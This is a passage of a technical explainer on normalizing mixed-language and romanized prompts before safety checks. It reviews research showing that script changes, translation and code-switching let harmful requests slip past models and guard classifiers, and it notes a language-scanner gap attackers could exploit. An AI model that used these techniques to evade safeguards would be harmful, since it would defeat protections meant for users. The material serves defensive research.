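# Normalizing mixed-language prompts before safety checks: language identification, back-transliteration and translation to English

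## Why the same request can pass a safety check in another script or language mix

Developers protect large language models against harmful requests in two main ways. In safety training, they show a model many requests it should decline and adjust it until it declines them. Many also add a guard model, a separate classifier that labels the user's prompt, the response or both, for example as "safe" or "unsafe". The application blocks what the guard flags. The model that answers the user is called the target model.

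Both protections depend on examples, and most of the examples are in English. According to *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026), this is partly because native speakers who will write harmful prompts for research are slow and expensive to recruit, and language models often refuse to translate such prompts. *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) reports that English and a few other well-covered languages also dominate the training data of guard models, and that low-resource languages (those with little text to train on) often enter that data only through machine translation.

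A classifier trained this way has learned from particular strings of characters. Language models process text as tokens, short chunks from a fixed vocabulary, and a Hindi sentence in Devanagari script shares almost no tokens with the same sentence in Latin letters. If the training data included only one of these scripts, the classifier may classify the same sentence differently in the other.

In 2023, Yong and colleagues got harmful requests past GPT-4's safeguards by translating them into low-resource languages. According to *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026), Deng and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of this problem in 2024 and found that unsafe output was about three times as common in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

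The effect of translating a harmful request varies much more among current models. Neuwinger and colleagues tested open models on 200 harmful requests in up to 60 languages. Olmo-3.1-32B complied with none of the English originals but with 13.7% of the translations. Qwen3.5-27B complied with at most 0.5% in either case, and Llama-3.3-70B complied more often in English (13.0%) than in translation (5.3%). *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared 61 configurations of commercial models, each a model at one sampling setting, in ten languages. Of these, 22 failed most often in English, including all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok. Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok looked safer in other languages only because it had not understood the prompts, but they found incomprehension in 2.2% of its answers, far too few to explain the gap. Translating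 a whole prompt is therefore an unreliable way to get past a current model's safeguards. The evidence on mixing languages and changing scripts is different.

### A harmless example and the path it takes

A user might ask a pharmacy's chatbot, "Meri dawai expire ho gayi hai, can I still take it?" The first half is Hindi for "my medicine has expired", and the second half is English.

The writer mixes two languages in one text, which is called code-switching or code-mixing. The language changes between the clauses and also within the first one, where the English word "expire" appears among Hindi words. The writer also spells the Hindi words in Latin letters. This is transliteration, which changes the script but keeps the words and their sounds. Transliteration into Latin letters is called romanization. Translation replaces the words and keeps the meaning, so "meri dawai" becomes "my medicine".

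Switching scripts or mixing languages is not a sign of bad intent. *Script Gap* (2025) describes an Indian maternal health service where 56% of messages are romanized. But a guard trained on English and on Hindi in Devanagari may have seen little such text.

Canonicalization, or normalization, is an attempt to repair the mismatch at the input. It converts a text that people could write in many ways into one standard form and runs the safety check on that. For the medicine question the full path looks like this:

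| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Identify languages and scripts | All letters are Latin; "meri dawai" and "ho gayi hai" are Hindi; "expire" and "can I still take it" are English |
| Restore the script (back-transliteration) | मेरी दवाई expire हो गई है, can I still take it? |
| Translate to English (pivot translation) | My medicine has expired, can I still take it? |
| Check | The guard classifies the English sentence; the right verdict is "safe" |

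The English sentence in the third row is the normalized copy. Some systems skip a step, for instance by translating straight from the romanized text, and some keep the original prompt beside the copy.

### How to score a check

A guard can go wrong by missing a harmful prompt or by flagging a harmless one, and each error has its own measure:

- recall = harmful prompts flagged ÷ all harmful prompts
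- false positive rate = harmless prompts flagged ÷ all harmless prompts

Neither recall nor the false positive rate is enough to judge a guard on its own. A guard that never flags anything has a false positive rate of zero, so *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, highlights low false positive rates only for guards that catch at least half of the harmful prompts. Many studies also report F1, a score that combines recall with precision, the share of flagged prompts that are harmful. Macro-F1 is the average F1 across all classes.

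*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a "script-to-label shortcut", in which non-Latin letters alone raise a guard's unsafe score. A guard with this shortcut can have high recall on harmful prompts in Bengali script, but it also blocks harmless prompts in that script.

Two further measures apply to the target model. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer. Over-refusal is the refusal of requests that the model should have answered. The two often trade against each other. GPT-OSS-20B, in the tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, kept its ASR at or below 0.5% on plain and translated prompts, but it refused 31.8% of harmless prompts built to resemble the HarmBench attacks. (That figure may be too high, since human raters accepted only 65% of the "harmless" labels they reviewed.)

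Attack success rate (ASR) needs careful interpretation because studies define success differently. Some count a reply only if it contains useful harmful content, while others count any reply that is not a refusal, even if the model misread the prompt and answered a different question.

### The same Bangla prompts in three written forms

The cleanest comparison of written forms uses Bangla, whose roughly 250 million speakers write it in Bengali script, in Latin letters, and mixed with English, Hindi or Urdu. Kabir and colleagues collected 10,245 prompts from six public datasets, sorted them into four levels (safe, offensive, harmful, severe), and produced each prompt in all three forms. The test set has 2,049 prompts, 1,351 of them unsafe. Because each prompt has the same label in every form, any difference in a safety check's verdict between forms must come from how the prompt is written.

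They then had six language models and three existing guard models classify the prompts. The table gives the share of unsafe prompts that each system labeled safe (100% minus its recall) and the false positive rate in the two pure forms.

| System | Missed, native script | Missed, code-mixed | Missed, romanized | False positives, native | False positives, romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 47.4% | 47.3% | 49.1% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
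| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.2% | 46.8% | 60.7% | 0.6% | 3.7% |
| Command A+ | 49.2% | 57.9% | 87.8% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 51.8% | 55.5% | 61.2% | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.8% | 37.7% | 54.4% | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| TigerLLM (Bangla-specialized) | 47.6% | 49.6% | 67.4% | 1.4% | 2.6% |
| **Mean of the six models** | **47.0%** | **49.1%** | **63.4%** | **0.8%** | **1.9%** |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3% | 60.1% | 51.8% | 1.0% | 19.8% |
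| PolyGuard-Qwen | 32.7% | 35.2% | 60.4% | 2.3% | 5.6% |
| IndicGuard | 30.3% | 32.3% | 62.9% | 10.6% | 4.7% |

Romanization causes most of the loss in accuracy. PolyGuard and IndicGuard, the two guards that do best on native script, miss about twice as many unsafe prompts when the text is in Latin script. Llama Guard 3 seems to be the exception, with slightly fewer misses, but its false positive rate rises from 1.0% to 19.8%, so it is flagging more safe and unsafe prompts alike rather than getting better at recognizing harm. Even the low false positive rates in the table are probably too favorable, because 576 of the 698 safe test prompts are templated customer complaints about products, and few of them resemble borderline requests.

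Kabir and colleagues suspect that spelling is part of the cause. Romanized Bangla has no standard orthography, and it loses distinctions that the Bengali alphabet keeps, such as vowel length and the difference between several consonants that are all written as "s". Gemma 4's results barely changed across forms, though, so a model can learn to handle the variation. The team's own small classifier, trained on all three forms, missed at most 1.0% in any of them.

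For a normalization pipeline, the first column matters as much as the third, because the average model already passes 47.0% of unsafe prompts in correct Bengali script. Perfect back-transliteration would only bring romanized prompts back to that level. Any larger gain would require translating into a language that the check handles better, or improving the check itself.

The code-mixed column is harder to interpret. The average rises by only about two points, and it made little difference to the models' scores whether the inserted words were English, Hindi or Urdu. But a program made these prompts by translating each one, matching the words of the translation to the original, and swapping in about 40% of the translated words. A translation model also wrote the romanized versions, and nobody checked either set by hand. People who mix languages follow grammatical habits that this procedure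 ignores, and people who romanize spell less consistently than a machine does. The benchmark also has no prompts that are both mixed and fully romanized, as the medicine question is.

The models' answers got worse along with their labels. Kabir and colleagues had the six models respond to the unsafe prompts, counting a response as appropriate if it refused or safely redirected a harmful request, or gave a useful reply to a merely offensive one. The share of appropriate responses fell from 78.3% in native script to 77.0% in mixed form and 68.0% when romanized. GPT-4.1 mini refused one dangerous request in Bengali script and in mixed form, but gave specifics when the same words were written in Latin letters. Having each model screen its own input and refuse whatever it classified as harmful or severe lowered harmful compliance by only about five points. PolyGuard and IndicGuard were better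 filters, reducing average compliance from about 35% to between 16.5% and 22.6%, depending on the guard and the form. But on native script they also blocked more than 60% of the offensive prompts that called for an answer.

### Changing the script, or only part of the prompt

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, ran a narrower test of script alone. In their setup, a user makes a harmful request and supplies a web address, and the model must decide whether to use its tool to fetch the page, a decision they call tool admission. They respelled 296 Hindi and Chinese requests in Latin letters without changing the wording. They used ITRANS, a systematic scheme for Indian scripts, for the Hindi requests and pinyin, the standard romanization of Chinese, for the Chinese ones.

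Across four commercial models, average admission was 39.1% for the English originals, 43.4% for the Hindi translations and 43.9% for the Chinese ones. Changing the script raised it to 69.7% for Hindi and 74.4% for Chinese. Translation therefore added less than five points, and the change of script added another 26 to 31. Admission rose for every model, but by very different amounts. The increase was about 7 points in each language for Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 42.5 points in Hindi and 57.4 in Chinese for Claude Haiku 4.5.

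The increase here was in the rate of tool calls, and a model that fetches a page can still refuse to help afterwards. Ambiguity may also explain some of the increase, because many Chinese characters share a pinyin spelling and a model may open the page to resolve an unclear request.

Ifebi and colleagues measured refusals on three small open models. They paired each of 385 harmful English prompts with a harmless twin and altered the pairs in several ways across 18 languages. For code-switching, they translated only the words that separate the harmful prompt from its twin and left the rest in English. For transliteration, they translated the whole prompt and then changed its script. On Llama-3.1-8B, harmful Hindi prompts succeeded 15% of the time in their usual script and 99% of the time when romanized. Transliterating harmful Korean prompts raised their success rate on Aya-Expanse-8B from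 14% to 98%. Code-switching had a less extreme effect but worked across a wider range of languages, with success rates of 82% for Yoruba and 85% for Zulu on the Llama model.

These are the most dramatic numbers in the literature on romanized prompts, but they probably overstate the danger, because any reply that the judge model did not class as a refusal counted as a success. Ifebi and colleagues discarded incoherent replies, but they filtered them by language, length and character encoding, not by whether they answered the question. A fluent, harmless reply that misunderstood the prompt would therefore still count as a success.

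They also trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activations. It could usually separate harmful from harmless prompts, even in languages where the model went on to comply. They think the model represents the harm, but too weakly to trigger a refusal. For romanized text, they suggest instead that the internal signal of harm breaks down before it reaches the refusal mechanism. Their layer-by-layer measurements come from translated prompts, so the explanation for romanized text remains a conjecture.

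When a prompt mixes languages, it may also matter which part is in which language. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) split harmful prompts into a request part and an operation part. In the harmless sentence "Explain step by step how to repair a bicycle tyre", "explain step by step" is the request and "repair a bicycle tyre" is the operation. They translated one part or the other into Chinese or Spanish and kept the surrounding frame in English, for 190 behaviors and four models.

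In three of the four comparisons on Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek, the models refused about 5.3 percentage points less often when the operation was in the foreign language than when the request was. In the fourth, the difference was half a point in the other direction. None of the four differences was statistically significant after Zhou and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. In a later, exploratory run, Mistral Small 4 showed a gap of 13.7 points for Spanish, which remained significant after correction. GPT-5.4-mini refused at least 97.4% of the prompts in every combination.

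Hiding the harmful content in another language may help an attacker somewhat on some models. The design does not show whether position is the reason, because the operation part is longer than the request part (an average of 14.3 characters against 5.3 in the Chinese translations), so translating it puts more foreign text into the prompt.

### Refusal or confusion

In *IndicJR*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) tested 12 models in 12 South Asian languages and found, contrary to some other studies, that jailbreaks succeeded less often with romanized text than with native script. The success rate fell from 0.755 in native script to 0.416 for romanized prompts and 0.488 for prompts that combined the two scripts line by line. The drop appeared in every language, ranging from 0.23 in Tamil to 0.43 in Urdu.

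The scoring explains a good part of the disagreement. This part of IndicJR required the model to answer in JSON, a rigid data format, and declare that it would comply, refuse or abstain. The program recorded malformed output as an abstention, which does not count as a jailbreak. A model confused by romanized text therefore looked safer in IndicJR, whereas in Minionese a confused model that produced a fluent wrong answer looked less safe.

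A second difference is that the tasks behind IndicJR's jailbreak figure were harmless Wikipedia passages wrapped in phrasing that attackers use, such as an order to ignore previous instructions. The figure measures how often a model went along with such phrasing, and is little evidence of whether it would hand over something dangerous. When Pattnayak and Chowdhuri dropped the JSON requirement, nearly all models complied nearly all the time. They attribute the script effect largely to how tokenizers break up romanized words, although the correlations they report for this are only about 0.3 in magnitude. The effect also varied widely across models. Gemma 2 9B dropped by 0.64, GPT-4o by 0.09, and the Indian model Sarvam 1 hardly at all.

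The Bangla data show the same kind of confusion. Four of the six models that Kabir and colleagues tested complied with harmful requests more often when the requests were romanized. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, went from 44.2% to 53.0%. The other two complied much less: Command A+ fell from 32.0% to 17.8% and TigerLLM from 39.8% to 21.9%. Kabir and colleagues conclude that these two models probably did not understand the romanized prompts. Both also stopped giving sensible replies to the merely offensive prompts, where a useful answer was the right response, so their lower compliance does not look like caution. Command A+ gave a sensible reply to 25.2% of the romanized offensive prompts, down from 71.0%.

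Nawal and colleagues tried to measure how common this is for translated text. They required four small open models to answer in Chinese or Hindi, then had another model sort 200 of the harmless answers. Only 40.0% were real refusals. In 51.5%, the model either cited difficulty with the language or produced nothing usable. Among the commercial models, more than three quarters of the harmless answers were refusals.

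If a model is safe only because it fails to understand a harmful prompt in romanized Bangla, that safety disappears when the next version reads romanized Bangla properly. It can disappear sooner if a pipeline gives the model a clean English translation of the prompt.

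## Detecting which scripts and languages a prompt contains

A pipeline has to identify the scripts and languages in a prompt before it can restore text to its native script or translate it. Scripts are easier to detect because Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, also gives each character one value for a property called Script, such as Latin, Devanagari or Bengali. A program can look up this value in a table almost instantly, without a model.

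The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Script Property* (2025) gives the value Common to spaces, most punctuation marks and the digits 0 to 9, which many scripts share. Most accents that attach to a letter have the value Inherited and take the script of that letter. A program that divides a text into script runs (stretches in a single script) has to assign each Common character to a run, and the simplest rule gives it the script of the character before it. That usually works, but in "gamma (γ) is" it assigns the opening bracket to Latin and the closing one to Greek. Circled and squared Latin letters also have the value Common, so a pipeline should convert them to plain letters before looking up their script.

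If the Hindi words of the medicine question were in Devanagari, as in "मेरी दवाई expire हो गई है, can I still take it?", the lookup would find four runs: Devanagari, Latin, Devanagari, Latin. The script would change exactly where the language does. But the user typed "Meri dawai expire ho gayi hai, can I still take it?", in which the lookup finds a single Latin run.

Hundreds or even thousands of languages use the Latin script, so detecting it tells us almost nothing about which language the prompt is in. Other scripts narrow the choice but don't always identify a single language. The test set in *Bhasha-Abhijnaanam* (Madhani, Khapra and Kunchukuttan, 2023) covers 22 Indian languages, nine of them in Devanagari. Radoła, Crego and Yvon (2026), in *Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Utterances with Integer Linear Programming*, call code-switching in non-Latin scripts a simple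 matter of script identification. That is true of Hindi in Devanagari mixed with English, but not of Hindi mixed with Marathi, since both use Devanagari.

### One label for the whole text

Most language identification (LID) tools give a text a single label. Many of them run on fastText, a small and fast classifier. It breaks each word into short letter sequences, so that "dawai" yields "daw", "awa", "wai" and others. Each sequence has a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. The classifier adds up the vectors within each word and averages over the words, which gives one vector e(w) for the text w. Each language l has a vector b(l) of its own, and its probability is

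P(l | w) = exp(b(l) · e(w)) ÷ Σₖ exp(b(k) · e(w))

where the sum runs over all the languages k that the tool knows. The language whose typical letter sequences best match the text gets the highest probability. Because the probabilities always add up to 1, text in a language outside the list still gets divided among the languages on it.

In 2005 McNamee called identifying the language of long European-language documents "a solved problem suitable for undergraduate instruction". *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (2026) recounts how research then moved on to closely related languages, rare languages, short texts and code-switching. Production systems at companies such as Meta and Google still focus on a few hundred widely spoken languages.

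Languages are much harder to identify in ordinary web text than in long, clean documents. For *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 373,230 lines from web pages in 109 language varieties, then ran eight common tools on them. Averaged over the languages each tool covers, F1 ranged from 43.5 to 79.3, and half the tools scored in the 60s. GlotLID, the tool with the widest coverage, scored 68.6 on these lines and 96.5 on FLORES+, a benchmark of professionally translated sentences.

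Large language models did not solve language identification in tests by Ortiz Suarez and colleagues. On 76 widely covered languages, GPT-5 scored 91.8 and GlotLID 93.5. On 1,351 languages, the scores were 70.3 and 90.0, but this gap overstates GlotLID's advantage because its training data for most rare languages came from Bible translations, and the test also included Bible text. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may do better. Still, GlotLID needs a tiny fraction of the computing power, which matters because this step has to run on every prompt.

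Prompts are often short, and the language of short texts is the hardest to identify. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues removed all lines of fewer than 10 characters because they did not consider language identification meaningful at that length. The Indian-language tool of Madhani and colleagues was least reliable on romanized inputs of fewer than ten words. Radoła and colleagues found that GlotLID gave the correct language an average probability of 0.98 for a whole sentence but only 0.31 for a single word. It labeled the fragment "i the same lady how u doing" as Norwegian.

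### One label for each word

For a mixed prompt, even a perfect sentence-level tool gives the wrong kind of answer. Token-level identification labels every word or token separately. For the medicine question, the correct labels are:

| Meri | dawai | expire | ho | gayi | hai | can | I | still | take | it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Hindi | English | Hindi | Hindi | Hindi | English | English | English | English | English |

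The question has six English words and five Hindi words, so a tool that picks the majority language would label it English. The pipeline would then skip the conversion and pass the question to the guard with its first half still in romanized Hindi. If the tool counted the borrowed word "expire" as Hindi, which is defensible because Hindi speakers use it all the time, Hindi would have the majority, six to five. The pipeline might then send the whole question to a Hindi transliterator, which would respell "can I still take it" in Devanagari.

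In *MixLID*, Hong, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to identify the language and script of each token, covering 111 language-script combinations. It builds on mmBERT-small, a multilingual model that turns each token into a vector reflecting the surrounding sentence. A final layer then assigns the token one of 114 labels, one for each combination and one each for numbers, punctuation and symbols.

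Training has two stages. The first uses 123.4 million single-language examples, in which nearly every word takes the label of its sentence. The second uses about 634,000 examples, most of which mix languages. About 510,000 of them come from the ACS corpus, a collection of code-switched sentences with a label for every word, which Hong and colleagues joined in groups of up to four to make longer inputs. A program made the rest from single-language texts by replacing English words with loanwords derived from them in other languages, or the reverse. Where a dictionary had a match, the program made the swap with a probability of 70%.

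Both stages minimize the same quantity, the cross-entropy loss:

L(θ; x, y) = −(1 ÷ |I|) × Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, i; θ), summed over all i in I

Here x is the sequence of tokens, I is the set of labeled positions, |I| is the size of that set, and yᵢ is the correct label at position i. p(yᵢ | x, i; θ) is the probability that the model, with its current parameters θ, assigns to the correct label. A token whose correct label gets a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the sum, and one whose correct label gets 0.1 adds about 2.30, so confident mistakes dominate the training. Because each labeled token adds its own term, the model has to label the inserted words correctly as well as the words in the sentence's main language.

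On the ACS test set, which covers 11 language pairs, MixLID labeled 93.2% of the words correctly. Polyglot Tagger, another token-level model, reached 71.6%. Google's older CLD3 reached 54.6%, and MaskLID, a method built on GlotLID, reached 33.6%. CLD3 and Polyglot Tagger both did best on Chinese-English, the only pair in which a word's script identifies its language.

Hong and colleagues also tested each training stage alone. With only the first stage, the model identified the language of 99.7% of the single-language sentences in FLORES+ but correctly labeled only 53.8% of the words in the mixed-language sentences in ACS. Training with only the second stage raised the ACS figure to 87.3%, and using both stages raised it to 93.2% with no loss on FLORES+.

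MixLID's lead over the older tools is probably smaller than the ACS results suggest. MixLID was trained and tested on different parts of that corpus, and a program assigned the reference labels. On CodeMixBench, which was not in the training data, MixLID reached 94.5% and Polyglot Tagger 85.6%, a lead of 9 points, compared with 22 on ACS.

A more serious limitation for the medicine question is that MixLID has labels for Hindi, Bengali and Tamil in their native scripts but not in Latin letters. Neither test includes a pair with romanized text. Since the model never learned to recognize romanized Hindi, it would probably assign "meri dawai" to a language that normally uses the Latin script.

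### Getting word labels from a sentence-level tool

Token-level training needs mixed text in which somebody or something has labeled every word, and for most language pairs no such text exists. MaskLID, which Kargaran and colleagues published in 2024, avoids the need for it by running an ordinary sentence-level tool several times:

1. Predict one language for the whole text.
2. Check each word by itself. If the predicted language is among the few most likely languages for that word, assign the word to it and remove the word from the text.
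3. If enough text remains, start again with what is left. Otherwise stop.

Radoła and colleagues repeat an example in which a student mixes Turkish and English. The method's first pass predicts Turkish and removes the Turkish words. The second pass identifies the remaining words, "deadline crash walking I heard it at study", as English. Because the method uses GlotLID as its base model, it can in principle recognize any pair among some 2,000 languages.

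MaskLID has two weaknesses. The first is that step 2 relies on scores for single words, which are poor in GlotLID. Radoła and colleagues therefore trained a replacement model that covers 125 languages in Latin script, using isolated words as well as sentences. This raised the average probability of the correct language for a single word from 0.31 to 0.50. For Hindi and Nepali, they added romanized training text. The second weakness is that MaskLID never reassigns a word. In a sentence mixing Wolof and French, it assigned the French word "vraiment" to Wolof in the first pass. The remaining French was too short for a second pass, so MaskLID reported only Wolof.

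Their solution is to choose all the labels at once with integer linear programming, a standard technique for finding the best combination of yes-or-no choices under a set of constraints. Let c(l,t) be the score of language l for word t, and let y(l,t) be 1 if the program assigns word t to language l and 0 if it does not. The program then looks for the assignment that maximizes

Σₗ Σₜ c(l,t) × y(l,t)

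Without constraints, each word would be assigned every language for which it has a positive score. One constraint therefore allows at most one language per word. With this constraint alone, each word would get its highest-scoring language, so a ten-word sentence could be labeled with ten languages. Another constraint caps the number of languages in the sentence, for instance at two.

With only these constraints, the program finds two languages almost everywhere, because splitting off a few words nearly always raises the total a little. For example, it labeled part of "i think i shoud stop going for swimming now" as Papiamento, a Portuguese-based creole. The full version subtracts a fixed penalty for each language it uses, gives words in the second language less weight than words in the first, and requires a minimum number of characters before a language counts. It also assigns a word to the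 main language whenever that language is among the ten most likely for the word, so a German sentence is labeled as German throughout even if some of its words look more Dutch. Radoła and colleagues also tried limiting the number of switches, but this doubled the running time and hardly changed the results.

They scored each method by exact match, the share of texts for which it returned exactly the right set of languages:

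| Test texts | MaskLID with GlotLID | MaskLID with better word scores | Integer program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-language, average | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Mixed, average | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Turkish-English | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| Spanish-English | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Hindi-English, romanized | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Nepali-English, romanized | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.38 |

Over single-language and mixed texts together, the average rose from 0.54 to 0.71. But on romanized Hindi-English, the kind of text in the medicine question, the best balanced version still got two texts in three wrong. It found 65% of the languages present, so it usually erred by missing one language or adding a wrong one.

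Romanization cannot fully explain the poor results, because Spanish-English results were about as bad. The second language averages only 11 to 13 characters per text in the Spanish, Hindi and Nepali sets, against 19 in the Turkish-English set. Any method has trouble identifying a language from so few characters, but those characters may be the part that matters for a safety check.

Removing the penalty and the other extra rules raised the program's exact match on mixed texts from 0.54 to 0.67, but lowered it to 0.04 on single-language texts. A pipeline with that setting would send nearly every plain English prompt through an unnecessary conversion. The balanced version takes about 25 seconds for 80 sentences on a desktop computer, or 0.3 seconds each, and the time grows in proportion to the number of candidate languages.

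### How much harder romanized text is

Madhani and colleagues found that their tool IndicLID identified Indian languages with 98.6% accuracy in their native scripts and 80.4% in romanized sentences. It mostly confused closely related languages, such as Hindi with Urdu, Punjabi and Maithili, or Konkani with Marathi.

Benton, Gutkin and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification*. Hindi and Urdu share no letters in their native scripts, so even one character separates them, but in Latin script they share all their letters and much of their vocabulary, and neither has a standard spelling. The word for "complete" appears as "sampoorn", "samporan", "sampuran" and "sumpoorn" in both. The first half of the medicine question is equally good Hindi and Urdu, so no tool could identify the language from those words alone.

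Part of the gap came from the training data. Very little romanized text with reliable labels exists, so Madhani and colleagues used a program to romanize native-script sentences. The program spelled each word the same way every time, while people's spellings vary. When they tested IndicLID on sentences romanized by the same program, accuracy rose from 80.4% to 96.0%. Results based on machine-romanized test data may therefore overstate accuracy on text that people romanize themselves.

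Benton and colleagues made the training text more varied. For each word, their program generated eight plausible spellings and picked one at random, favoring likelier ones. A simple fastText classifier trained only on this synthetic text reached an F1 of 85.4 on the same 20-language test. The best earlier system, a larger neural model, had reached 74.7. Adding romanized text from the web raised the classifier's score to 88.2. Most of the test is full Wikipedia sentences that people respelled in Latin letters, so it contains little of the slang and abbreviation found in real chat. Each sentence also has only one language label.

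General-purpose tools do much worse. In 2023 Madhani and colleagues found that CLD3 was the only common tool that supported any romanized Indian language, and it supported only Hindi. *CHALIS* (2026) tested four widely used tools on European languages and reported that transliteration was "catastrophic across the board". The tools did better with missing accents and with letters swapped for look-alikes from another script.

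A word-level tagger can have high overall accuracy but still do poorly on the romanized language. Bontempo (2026), in *EnTaCs*, trained a tagger for YouTube comments that mix English with romanized Tamil. It labeled 93.3% of the words in the validation data correctly. The F1 was 0.932 for English and 0.963 for the class of numbers, punctuation and ambiguous words, but only 0.638 for Tamil. Some words are ambiguous, such as "mass", which is spelled the same in both languages.

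These figures are compatible only if Tamil made up at most about 13% of the words in the validation data, because the tagger's errors on Tamil must fit within the 6.7% of all words it got wrong. Yet in the full set of comments, the tagger labeled an average of 62.8% of the words as Tamil. Its accuracy on real comments may therefore be well below 93.3%. The training labels are also weak, since they cover only about 3,500 words and the one person who assigned them was not proficient in Tamil.

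In *IndicTriMix*, Mishra, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) mixed English and Hindi with a third language, either Bengali or Gujarati, all in Latin letters. They built the training sentences by rule, combining phrases from translations of the same sentence, so they knew each word's label in advance. For the test, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 1,100 mixed sentences and two trilingual experts labeled the words. F1 was about 0.99 for English, 0.97 for Bengali and 0.92 for Gujarati, but between 0.76 and 0.78 for Hindi.

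Hindi had scored 0.99 on held-out sentences made by the same rules as the training data, so the synthetic test was again much too easy. Mishra and colleagues suggest that overlapping vocabulary and spelling explain part of the drop. They also note that some of the sets contain few Hindi words, so a few errors can change the score a lot. Hindi scored from 0.34 to 0.65 on a second group of expert-labeled sentences. The weakness is clear, but its size is uncertain. A service whose users mix only Hindi and English would also avoid the confusion between Hindi and closely related languages.

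### What happens after the label

The label is usually used for routing, which sends the text to the transliterator or translator for its language. Some guard systems, such as X-Guard, have a routing module for this. The harm from a wrong label depends on the next step. If the pipeline restores the native script, mislabeling Hindi as Urdu produces Perso-Arabic letters where the guard may need Devanagari. If it translates straight into English, the same mistake may do little harm, because the words mean the same in both languages. Mislabeling romanized Hindi as English is worse in either case, because the pipeline then doesn't convert the text at all.

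A service can reduce such errors by using what it knows about its users. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* criticizes the habit of choosing a label from a worldwide list without regard to context. The pharmacy's chatbot could consider only the languages its customers are likely to write, which would also make the integer program run faster. The pipeline would then mislabel messages in any other language, unless it can abstain.

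Abstaining means declining to act on a label with a low probability. IndicLID does this to save time. It runs a fast classifier on romanized text, accepts the result if the top probability exceeds 0.6, and otherwise passes the text to a slower model. The combination was right 80.4% of the time, compared with 71.5% for the fast classifier alone, but it handled only about 10 sentences per second instead of 37,000. A safety pipeline could similarly give uncertain prompts extra processing, such as checking them in more than one form. But the threshold is useful only if the probabilities are meaningful, and Radoła and colleagues list well-calibrated probabilities among the field's open problems.

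An application can also refuse every language it does not expect. LLM Guard, a toolkit for screening prompts and responses, has a scanner that does this. According to its documentation, Protect AI's *Language Scanner*, the scanner identifies the language of a prompt and compares it with a list the developer has approved. The documentation's example approves only English. The scanner is intended to stop jailbreaks in other languages, but it does not judge content, so it also blocks harmless questions in those languages. On an input of 1,362 characters or tokens (the documentation does not specify which), it took between 8 and 339 milliseconds on average, depending on the hardware.

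According to the documentation, the underlying model recognizes 22 languages, but the page lists only 20. The list includes Hindi and Urdu but not Bengali, Tamil or Korean. The model may label a prompt in an unlisted language as another language, or no label may reach the threshold. If no label reaches it, the scanner accepts the prompt as valid and gives it a risk score of 0, which attackers could exploit.

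With an English-only list, the result for the medicine question therefore depends on how the scanner labels it. If the scanner labels it English, the question passes, even though half its words are Hindi. If the scanner labels it Hindi, the pharmacy rejects a customer's reasonable question about an expired medicine. The question also passes if the mixture leaves the scanner without a confident label.

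## Converting romanized text back to its native script

Once the pipeline has labeled "Meri dawai" and "ho gayi hai" as Hindi, it can rewrite them in Devanagari, because the Hindi in a guard's training data is more likely to be in that script. Back-transliteration is harder than romanization because romanizing a text discards distinctions that the native script makes, and the converter has to recover them.

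### Why one Latin spelling can stand for several words

Without a standard spelling, people who romanize write down roughly what they hear, so their spellings vary. To build the Dakshina dataset, which covers 12 languages, Roark, Wolf-Sonkin and colleagues (2020) asked native speakers how they would write individual words in Latin letters. In their paper, *Processing South Asian Languages Written in the Latin Script*, they report that the average number of different spellings per word ranged from 1.7 in Sinhala to 4.2 in Gujarati and Urdu.

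Many people also leave out vowels. A Sinhala speaker may type "khmd" for "kohomada" ("how"). One of the Hindi sentences in Dakshina has "km" for कम ("less", usually "kam"), which a converter could easily mistake for "kilometer".

One Latin spelling can also match several native words. Sumanathilaka, Perera and colleagues (2025), in *Swa-bhasha Resource Hub*, mention "adaraya", which can be either of two Sinhala words, one meaning "love" and the other "aid". The medicine question has smaller ambiguities of the same kind. The "d" in "dawai" could be any of four Devanagari consonants (द, ध, ड or ढ), and each "a" could be short or long. The final "hai" could be है, the singular "is", or हैं, the plural and polite form, since many people type "hai" for both.

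Finally, some words should stay in Latin letters. A Bangla sentence in Dakshina about the "clear" command on a computer has "clear" in Latin letters but other English words, such as "terminal" and "text", in Bengali script. The romanized version has them all in Latin letters, so it doesn't show which ones to convert. In the medicine question, the word-level labels should keep "can I still take it" from being converted. Either form of "expire" is acceptable, because Hindi speakers write both "expire" and एक्सपायर, but the better choice is the one that appeared more often in the guard's training data.

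### Choosing the most probable original

Let x be the romanized text and y a candidate in the native script. The converter should choose the y that maximizes

P(y | x)

the probability that the writer meant y, given that they typed x. By Bayes' rule, P(y | x) = P(x | y) × P(y) ÷ P(x). Since P(x) is the same for every candidate, the converter can ignore it and maximize

P(x | y) × P(y)

This is called the noisy-channel form because it treats the writer's typing habits as a noisy channel that turned the intended text y into x. P(x | y) is the probability that someone who means y will type x, and P(y) is the probability of y as a piece of Hindi, regardless of how it is romanized.

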